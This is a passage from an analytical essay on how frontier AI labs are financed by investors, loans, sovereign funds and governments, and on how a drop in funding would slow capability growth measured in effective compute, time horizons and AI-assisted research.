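| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, an undisclosed sum from Nvidia, and $5–6 billion under discussion | About $45 billion, if the talks succeed | 1.8% |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | About $4.5 billion | 0.2% |
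| Humans& | $480 million | About $4.5 billion | 0.2% |

Future dilution would raise the required chances of success. If later share sales halved an early investor's stake, the required chance for Safe Superintelligence would double to 2.6%, which is still small. The same dilution at OpenAI would raise it above 100%, so even certain success wouldn't repay someone who had bought at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

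These labs are good evidence that some investors will invest before they see adoption, but the sums are small by frontier standards. The known and proposed investments in all four labs total about $21 billion over more than two years. One leading lab was plausibly spending that much each year on research compute by late 2026. Nvidia would also supply at least a third of the $21 billion, so ordinary investors would contribute even less.

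### SoftBank's loans and SpaceX's rockets

Some of the shareholders' money is borrowed. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest outside shareholders, sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025 to help pay for its investments. In March 2026 it took out a one-year loan of $40 billion, mainly to buy more of OpenAI.

SoftBank can't demand that money back from OpenAI, but it must repay its own lenders by a set date, so how long it can wait depends on whether it can refinance. It owned roughly 13% of OpenAI after the spring round, which would be worth about $160 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At a valuation of $300 billion, the stake would be worth $39 billion, slightly less than the loan. SoftBank could still repay because it has other assets, including most of the chip designer Arm, but it would be poorly placed to buy more shares when OpenAI most needed a buyer.

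xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found a different solution. In the third quarter of 2025 it lost about $1.5 billion on revenue of $107 million. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it with SpaceX shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Four months later, SpaceX listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion once its banks had used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

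Investors who wanted part of SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses therefore also had to buy part of an AI lab, xAI. It isn't clear from the listing how much they would have paid for xAI alone, but the listing gave the lab access to far more money than its own sales could have justified. xAI's position resembles Google DeepMind's inside Alphabet, except that xAI's owners arranged it after the lab had run up large losses.

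Few labs could copy this, because it takes a profitable or popular company whose owner is willing to buy the lab. Musk controlled both companies.

### What if the forecasts fail?

Disappointing sales could quickly change investors' minds. OpenAI forecast that its burn would fall slightly in 2027, to $40 billion, because it expected revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue reached only $50 billion, its annual rate in September 2026, and spending followed the plan, the burn would be $55 billion higher, at $95 billion.

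At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could raise $95 billion by selling 7.6% of the company. But investors would be unlikely to keep valuing it that highly if its sales were half of what it had forecast. At a valuation of $300 billion, it would have to sell 32% in a single year to raise the same amount. Weak sales would both increase the amount it needed to raise and lower its share price.

The example exaggerates the shortfall, because OpenAI would spend less on serving customers if it had fewer of them. It could also cut research. Its compute contracts would limit the savings in both cases.

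Investors care how adoption compares with the forecast behind the price they paid. If they had expected AI to spread over thirty years, OpenAI would have had a much lower valuation and probably a smaller research budget, but another slow year wouldn't have alarmed them. Valuations in late 2026 were based on much faster adoption. OpenAI's valuation was about 12 times the revenue it forecast for 2027, so an investor who doubted that forecast had good reason not to invest.

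Labs would keep the money they had already raised even if shareholders suddenly lost confidence. A disappointed Anthropic shareholder can sell to somebody else, but Anthropic keeps the cash. According to Mowshowitz, the founders' special shares also let them run the company more or less indefinitely, so outside shareholders would struggle to force them to cut research. He reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Managers who believe that are unlikely to cut research first.

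A loss of investor confidence would affect OpenAI much sooner, since the money it was raising would last only months. It would have to cut spending quickly or sell shares at a much lower price, and research is one of the few large costs it could reduce without immediately losing customers.

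## Would governments and sovereign funds pay instead?

MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in November 2026. Some governments want AI for security, prestige or an economy that no longer depends on oil, so they might keep funding it after ordinary shareholders stop.

Government funding would fully replace revenue only if it paid for frontier training itself with no expectation of sales, and governments rarely offer that. A *sovereign wealth fund* invests a state's savings, usually to earn a return. Many governments also subsidize chips, electricity and data centers on their own territory, but these can serve chatbots as easily as research.

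### Gulf and Singaporean stakes in the labs

| Investor | Labs | What is known about the amount |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI, Anthropic | Undisclosed |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Undisclosed |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Among its largest investors |

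Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), had a stake in xAI that became SpaceX shares after the two companies merged (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). GIC plans to keep its Anthropic shares now that Anthropic has listed, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

Press reports usually give the size of a whole funding round, which can make state funds look like bigger backers than they are. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, so MGX could have supplied at most a tenth.

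MGX's Anthropic stake was probably not much larger. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX put its gain at about $20 billion at the first day's closing price. If MGX had bought the whole stake in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, it would have paid roughly $7 billion. It also bought shares earlier and later, so the true cost could be well above or below that.

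In July 2026, MGX closed a $49 billion fund for AI investments (Ya Libnan, *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026). It plans to invest up to $10 billion a year (卜, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*). If one lab received all $10 billion, it would cover half of a $20 billion research budget, but MGX also buys data centers, software companies and drug developers.

Estimates of state investment in AI differ widely. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* cites an estimate from the consultancy Global SWF of $66 billion for AI and "digitalisation" in 2025 alone. Yet Global SWF's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts state investment in AI at only $21 billion over six years. The smaller figure probably leaves out most data centers and ordinary software. If so, the world's state investors together put about as much into AI companies in six years as one leading lab was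 plausibly spending on research compute in a single year.

Jack Selby, who runs the investor Peter Thiel's family office, said in spring 2026 that Middle Eastern money made up 25% of the capital going into AI. That seems high for the state funds alone. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of the year, while Gulf sovereign funds invested $53.9 billion in total, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). Even if all of that had gone to AI companies, it would have been only 13% of what they raised. Selby may have been including private Gulf investors and money that the funds place through venture capital firms.

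Anthropic's IPO alone raised $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). That was 50% more than the Gulf funds had invested in six months.

The funds could afford to do far more, since they manage about $5 trillion. A research budget of $20 billion would take 0.4% of that each year. If the budget doubled every year, to $40 billion, $80 billion and $160 billion, those three years would take 5.6% in total. The funds couldn't sell everything quickly, but they have enough wealth to pay for a lab's research for several years if their governments want them to.

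### What happened when the Gulf lost oil income

A war with Iran that began in February 2026 tested the Gulf states' commitment. Iran attacked its neighbors, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut their oil exports. DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) reported in March that the Gulf states might spend more at home. Mills, Uppal and Maccioni quoted a Gulf official who expected governments to look at the balance sheet after the war and then work out how to cover the losses.

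The five biggest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster rate than over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). By October, Global SWF expected Gulf funds to invest $136 billion over the year. Martin (2026) reports in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* that nearly half of their investment was going to the United States.

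By September, the region's oil exports had fallen by half or more, though higher prices made up for part of the loss. In *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding*, Weber, Sriram and colleagues (2026) thought only Qatar had pulled back from investing. A month later, Warner and Martin (2026) reported in *Qatar’s wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue* that Qatar's fund was still investing too.

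Saudi Arabia was more selective, cutting back its futuristic city and its golf tour but still funding Humain. In September it pledged $15 billion for AI inside the kingdom. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* describes a growing domestic role for sovereign funds across the region. If money became scarcer, a fund might therefore keep investing in AI but stop buying shares in American labs.

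These funds kept investing during the war despite a sharp fall in their governments' income. That is much weaker evidence that they would keep investing if AI companies lost value, because their AI stakes were gaining value all year.

### Building computing capacity at home

The Gulf's largest AI project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and others. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the cluster at $30 billion. Hancock gives the same sum for the entire campus, which seems too low because $6 billion per gigawatt would hardly pay for the buildings, let alone the chips.

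The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. By then, Iran had damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls and several smaller sites for the later stages, all of which would raise the cost per chip.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to leading AI models, which is a plan for inference. The cluster would help OpenAI reach customers. Its chips could also be used for research, but nobody has promised to keep them running for that purpose if the customers don't come.

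The European Union has a similar plan for its own territory. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe would build seven AI "gigafactories," or large computing centers, for about €30 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, all seven would total a little less than one gigawatt, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Taxpayers would supply only part of the €30 billion. The EU can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital cost from its budget, or about €5 billion in total, and host countries have to contribute at least as much. If they only matched the EU's share, private investors would need to supply the remaining €20 billion or so, and would want to see customers before investing.

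China's government spends much more, through several channels:

- The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in 2024 for its third round. It invests in chip factories and equipment.
- A national AI fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion.
- Bank of China, a state-owned bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing for AI companies over five years. Much of this is lending, which the companies have to repay.
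- Some cities give startups vouchers toward the cost of renting computers. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for them in 2025, or about $84 million.

These sums overlap and cover different periods, so adding them would be misleading. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that the Chinese government would account for about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of that year's AI capital spending. That is almost three times a $20 billion research budget.

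A subsidized data center doesn't necessarily help anyone train a frontier model. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused, according to Chinese news outlets. Local governments had paid for many separate data centers, often in remote places, but a large training run needs thousands of similar, closely connected chips. US export controls also keep Chinese buyers from getting the best chips, no matter how much their government spends.

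Chinese cities have come closer to paying for training by buying shares in labs. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute, so a few cities could pay for research on that scale. The $216 million is about 1% of what Anthropic was plausibly spending in late 2026.

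### Washington and the backstop

US government support has mostly gone to suppliers. In August 2025 the government bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with money from grants it had already awarded. In November it lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

President Trump also launched the Genesis Mission that month to build an AI platform for science using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The Energy Department announced $320 million of related investments in December 2025, about what a lab with a $20 billion annual research budget spends in six days.

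Since 2025, a tax rule has let a company that buys $100 billion of chips deduct the full cost from that year's taxable profit. Compared with spreading the deduction equally over five years, this postpones about $17 billion of tax, which works like an interest-free loan from the government. A lab that loses money has no profit to deduct the cost from, so the rule helps large, profitable companies such as Alphabet much more than OpenAI.

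In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. The credit would be worth up to $13 billion on a one-gigawatt data center that cost $38 billion. In November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that the government could provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for chips.

Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Friar later said that she had chosen the wrong word, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace any that failed. That is a good reason not to rescue a single badly run company, but it is weaker in a slump caused by slow adoption, which would hurt all of them at once.

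A loan guarantee would be a powerful substitute for revenue because it costs the government little as long as borrowers repay. If the US government guaranteed $100 billion of loans for chips, lenders would charge less interest and, more importantly, lend to companies they would otherwise refuse. If the borrowers failed immediately and the chips sold for 40% of their cost, taxpayers would owe $60 billion.

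US law generally requires agencies to budget for the expected loss when they make such a promise. With a one-in-five chance of that failure, the budget cost would be $12 billion. If forecasts of AI sales got worse and the chance rose to one in two, the cost would rise to $30 billion just as the labs began to need the guarantee.

OpenAI eventually got a large guarantee for its Ohio campus from Nvidia. Unlike the government, Nvidia earns money when the campus fills with chips.

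### Governments that buy the training itself

A few governments have paid directly for language models. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams for a program worth about 530 billion won ($390 million), which mostly provides chips and data for building national models. The same year, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer.

Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the earlier estimate of $22 million for 10²⁵ operations, this would cost about $14 million. A small country can easily afford that, but the resulting model is well behind the frontier.

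The US Defense Department's contracts with four labs are larger, at $800 million, but the department was mainly a customer paying to use AI in its own work. It is also an unusually demanding customer. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the military could use it. A lab that relied on the government for its whole research budget would find it much harder to refuse such demands.

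### The Manhattan Project and Apollo in today's money

Governments have paid for expensive technology that had no customers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA's budget reached about 0.8% during the Apollo moon program. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* applies those shares to today's GDP.

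| Yearly spending | In today's economy | Compared with one lab's research |
|---|---|---|
| One leading lab's research compute, late 2026 | $20 billion | 1 |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 6 times |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | $244 billion | 12 times |
| Capex planned by four hyperscalers for 2026 | $720–740 billion | 36 times |

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) estimates that Apollo spending, excluding NASA's other programs, peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project.

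A national project on either scale could therefore pay for the research of several labs, but it couldn't replace the hyperscalers' building program. Its budget would also become too small if research costs kept rising quickly. A Manhattan-sized budget would still cover one lab's research after three years if costs grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, but not if they doubled each year. If they quadrupled each year, they would exceed NASA's peak budget within two years.

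Epoch AI calculated that $244 billion a year for three years could pay for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, almost 6,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. It expected this spending to put training about two years ahead of schedule. Private companies were spending three times as much by 2026, but they divided their chips among many data centers and customers. A government's main advantage might be that it could use most of its chips for a single project.

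Congress would have to approve such a project. The federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in 2025. A $20 billion program would add about 1% to it, and a $122 billion program would add 7%, or roughly $900 for every American household.

Voters might object to the industry itself as well as the price. In November 2026, by CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Those votes can't prevent Congress from renting chips that are already running. But a member of Congress who wanted to rescue a lab would have to defend spending tax money on an industry that many voters didn't want nearby.

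Public programs are also slow. The European Commission announced its gigafactories in February 2025, and they were still a plan 21 months later. If a lab's research costs double every year, a budget that covered them at the start of a 21-month delay would cover less than a third of them by the end.

### Who would stay if AI didn't pay?

Sovereign funds have already had one large disappointment in technology. PIF and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala supplied about $60 billion of the first Vision Fund, which SoftBank launched in 2017 to invest in fast-growing companies. Several of its investments went badly, including the office-rental company WeWork, which later filed for bankruptcy. SoftBank hoped outside investors would also contribute to a second fund, but had to finance it with its own money. PIF and Mubadala continued to invest in technology, but did not keep backing SoftBank after those failures.

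MGX might keep investing a little longer than they did. Investors in a fund like its $49 billion one usually can't withdraw their money for years, so the fund could keep buying shares after they lost interest in AI. But those investors include foreign pension funds, which have no reason to accept losses for Abu Dhabi's sake. Abu Dhabi itself may be more patient, since it also wants American chips and computing capacity. To get access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. That agreement could keep some Emirati money in American AI even if returns were poor.

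OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026, while other investors hesitated over its price. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining its funding round, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. OpenAI's sales were rising at the time, so the funds may have been interested only because they expected a good return, though their interest looks like strategic patience.

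China's Big Fund is better evidence that a state will keep paying after bad results. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company whose businesses the fund had backed, entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2021, and a year later investigators detained several people who had run the fund on suspicion of corruption. The government then launched its largest round yet. Despite weak profits, it still wanted chips that other countries couldn't withhold. For the same reason, if AI sales disappointed, it would probably protect Chinese chip factories and data centers before any lab's most expensive experiments.

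The American precedents are less reassuring about how long political will lasts. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing, and by 1974 it had fallen by almost half. A government that took over funding a lab's research might lose interest before the work was finished.

A government would also have to decide to start paying. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that officials in Washington would be asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. He expected them to be persuaded by military fears, which don't depend on how many companies use chatbots.

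A comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* describes another route, in which AI can do many jobs before it can do AI research, and the effect on the economy alerts governments while they still have time to take control of the largest computing projects. Slow adoption would make that effect small, so officials would have to decide whether to take control based mostly on what AI could do in laboratories and military tests.

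## If investment fell, how much would capability growth slow?

If customers, lenders, shareholders and governments together provided much less money for AI than the labs had planned on, capability growth would slow. It wouldn't stop, because a research dollar buys more computation each year and researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

### From dollars to effective compute

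Forecasters often measure progress in *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation a lab uses, adjusted for how good its methods are. A method that trains an equally good model with a third of the computation triples effective compute. The yearly growth factors multiply:

*growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency*

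Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older forecast of when AI will transform the economy, uses the same three inputs.

If a lab's research spending grows 2.5 times a year, compute per dollar 1.4 times and efficiency 3 times, its effective compute grows by the product of the three, or 10.5 times a year. If spending stays flat, that growth falls to 4.2 times a year. These rates are illustrative, but the efficiency rate is close to published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes three estimates that range from about 2.8 to 4 times a year.

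Capability tends to rise by a roughly similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, so the speed of progress depends on how long that growth takes. A thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years at the faster rate and 4.8 years at the slower one. On these assumptions, a lab with flat spending would progress at about 60% of its former speed.

That result assumes that researchers keep finding better methods just as quickly, but their experiments need compute too. At the other extreme, efficiency might depend entirely on experimental compute. In the example, experimental compute grew 3.5 times a year before the slowdown (2.5 × 1.4) while efficiency grew 3 times, which is about 3.5 raised to the power 0.88. With flat spending, experimental compute grows only 1.4 times a year, so efficiency would grow about 1.34 times (1.4 raised to the same power).

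The table also includes a case in which half of efficiency growth comes from experiments and half from research labor, which keeps growing as before.

| Case | Spending | Compute per dollar | Efficiency | Effective compute | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| Flat spending, efficiency unaffected | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
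| Flat spending, efficiency half dependent on experiments | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Flat spending, efficiency wholly dependent on experiments | 1 | 1.4 | 1.34 | 1.9 | 10.9 |

Flat spending could leave progress at 27% to 61% of its former speed, depending on how heavily efficiency gains rely on experiments. The bottom row slightly understates progress in the first few years, because ideas get harder to find only as researchers use up the easier ones. If doubling the number of experiments immediately doubles the rate of discovery, the thousandfold increase takes about nine years instead of eleven.

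Halving the budget and then holding it flat causes a further delay. If the cut doesn't affect efficiency, the lab makes up the lost half in about six months. If efficiency depends wholly on experiments, the cut eventually sets the lab back by about two years, the time it takes compute per dollar to double.

A milder slowdown in spending would delay capability growth much less. If research spending still grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, a pace Anthropic's reserves could support for several years, the thousandfold increase would take between 3.8 and 5 years.

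### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the case in which efficiency depends wholly on experiments. They measured capability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons on software tasks doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and his co-authors' main equation can be written as:

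*growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)*

Here *s* is how strongly time horizon responds to effective compute, and *r* is how strongly efficiency responds to experiments. Growth rates are continuous, so a quantity that doubles in half the time has twice the growth rate. If *s* and *r* are constant and both kinds of compute grow together, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of time horizon.

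Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *s* is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share training methods but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for how well the amount of training data suited each model's size. The fit was slightly worse for the largest models, and they didn't consider evidence from two families decisive.

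They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than they would without the slowdown. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

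The forecast assumes that faster progress requires faster growth in compute, which recent progress has made less plausible. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizons of newer models double about every 3.5 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a trend that is twice as fast requires compute to grow twice as fast, unless *s* or *r* has changed. The post suggests that progress may depend less on growing compute than people had thought. If the rule did hold, flat spending in the illustrative case would lengthen a 3.5-month doubling time to 13 months.

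*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, is more pessimistic. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. The arithmetic is reasonable, since raw compute growing 1.4 times a year takes about 20 years to increase a thousandfold. But the calculation leaves out improvements in methods. The post also expressed doubt that training models to reason would create new abilities, and reasoning models have since achieved far more than that would suggest.

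Capability growth might slow somewhat even if the money doesn't run out. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and the trend reaches that limit around 2027. To keep training compute growing at the same rate after that, labs will have to use more chips, which would be especially hard during a funding shortage.

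The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate type of model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier examples, one by Tom Davidson and one by Epoch AI. Both models calculate research effort from the share of tasks that AI has automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers. Research effort then raises software efficiency, which multiplies the effect of training compute. In a model like this, a budget cut slows capability growth by reducing the compute for training, for experiments and for AI researchers.

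In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They expected slower growth in training compute and human labor to slow progress further, before counting any help from AI. Their later updates mostly moved the other way:

- In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).
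- By August, his median was November 2027, while his co-authors' were January 2029 and January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).
- In November, the whole group thought an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so they don't describe a funding crash. But they suggest that the timing of a crash would matter a lot. If AI is on track to take over research in 2027, a crash early that year could delay that step, while a crash in 2028 would hit labs that already had automated researchers.

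### How much can better methods do alone?

Efficiency gains come from better data as well as cleverer model designs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period and better models 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year, well below the 3 times a year in the example.

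Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of a 10²⁵-operation run, and some methods help much more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that couldn't afford bigger runs would miss such gains. Davidson guesses that this would slow progress only slightly, because labs probably measure their efficiency gains every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

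Small budgets can still produce large improvements. Magic, which develops coding models, has far fewer chips than a frontier lab. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching a leading open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with about 50 times less computation, in a run that cost around $500,000. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, and the resulting model beat every public open-weight base model the company tested. Magic compared the models on how well they predict text they haven't seen, which isn't the same as completing useful tasks, and the costs exclude the experiments that led to its methods.

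The frontier labs rarely publish similar measurements, but OpenAI did in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used *log-perplexity* to report how well OpenAI's models predict text after *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn from a very large body of text and code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of such probabilities over a whole test text, so lower is better.

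METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, tested on OpenAI's own code, found that progress in predicting that code sped up sharply in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

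This sudden improvement would be strong evidence that labs can progress without more money if better methods had caused it, but OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips it already had for larger runs. If so, the improvement partly reflects earlier spending and may not last. A lab in financial trouble could still benefit from a similar backlog of ideas and chips for a year or so.

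The acceleration may also matter less than it appears. METR noted in December that two broader measures of capability showed no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's method of measurement might have produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

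OpenAI's earlier models are better evidence that labs can progress without improving pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The two predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

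In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain if pretraining stopped improving. Among open-weight reasoning models that were equally good at predicting text, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% range: 35% to 75%). By this estimate, a lab that could no longer afford better pretraining would improve about half as fast as before.

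That may be too optimistic for a frontier lab in a slump. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, and developers of open-weight models can train on answers from stronger closed models. If those closed models stopped improving, the developers who train on their answers would progress more slowly too.

### How much of the research does AI already do?

AI assistance could replace some of the human labor that a lab can no longer afford. In the fall of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI assistance was already speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI.

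The estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the former pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a cause other than coding agents in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credits coding agents with that speedup because they weren't good enough yet. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. That would be a single improvement in methods, whereas the benefits of AI assistance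 could keep growing as the models get better.

Direct measurements of how much AI helps also differ. Anthropic employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. A METR study published in February 2026 found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues cite both figures, and Kokotajlo estimated a factor of two.

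If METR is right about Anthropic, efficiency doesn't depend wholly on compute. Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks the result counts against the extreme view that extra research labor barely helps without faster growth in compute. The result doesn't rule out compute limiting progress to several times the current pace. Compute for experiments could also have grown faster even if training compute didn't. Anthropic's total spending on compute was roughly quadrupling each year at the time.

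Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. In the flat-spending example, that speedup would return progress to about its former speed if efficiency didn't depend on experiments, and to about three quarters of that speed if efficiency half depended on them. This estimate is optimistic because AIs doing research also need chips to run on, but it implies that a lab with flat spending in 2027 might progress about as fast as labs did in 2024.

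### Using the chips that already exist

Data centers take so long to build that new capacity would keep opening after investment fell. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual construction time for a very large data center at one to three years. Meta's Hyperion campus will take four or five years. A developer that has already paid for most of a building will usually finish it, but may decide not to fill it with chips.

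A lab with few customers could also move chips from inference to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so if it lost all its customers but kept all its chips, it could double its research compute. That doubling would equal about six months of progress at the flat-spending rate of 4.2 times a year.

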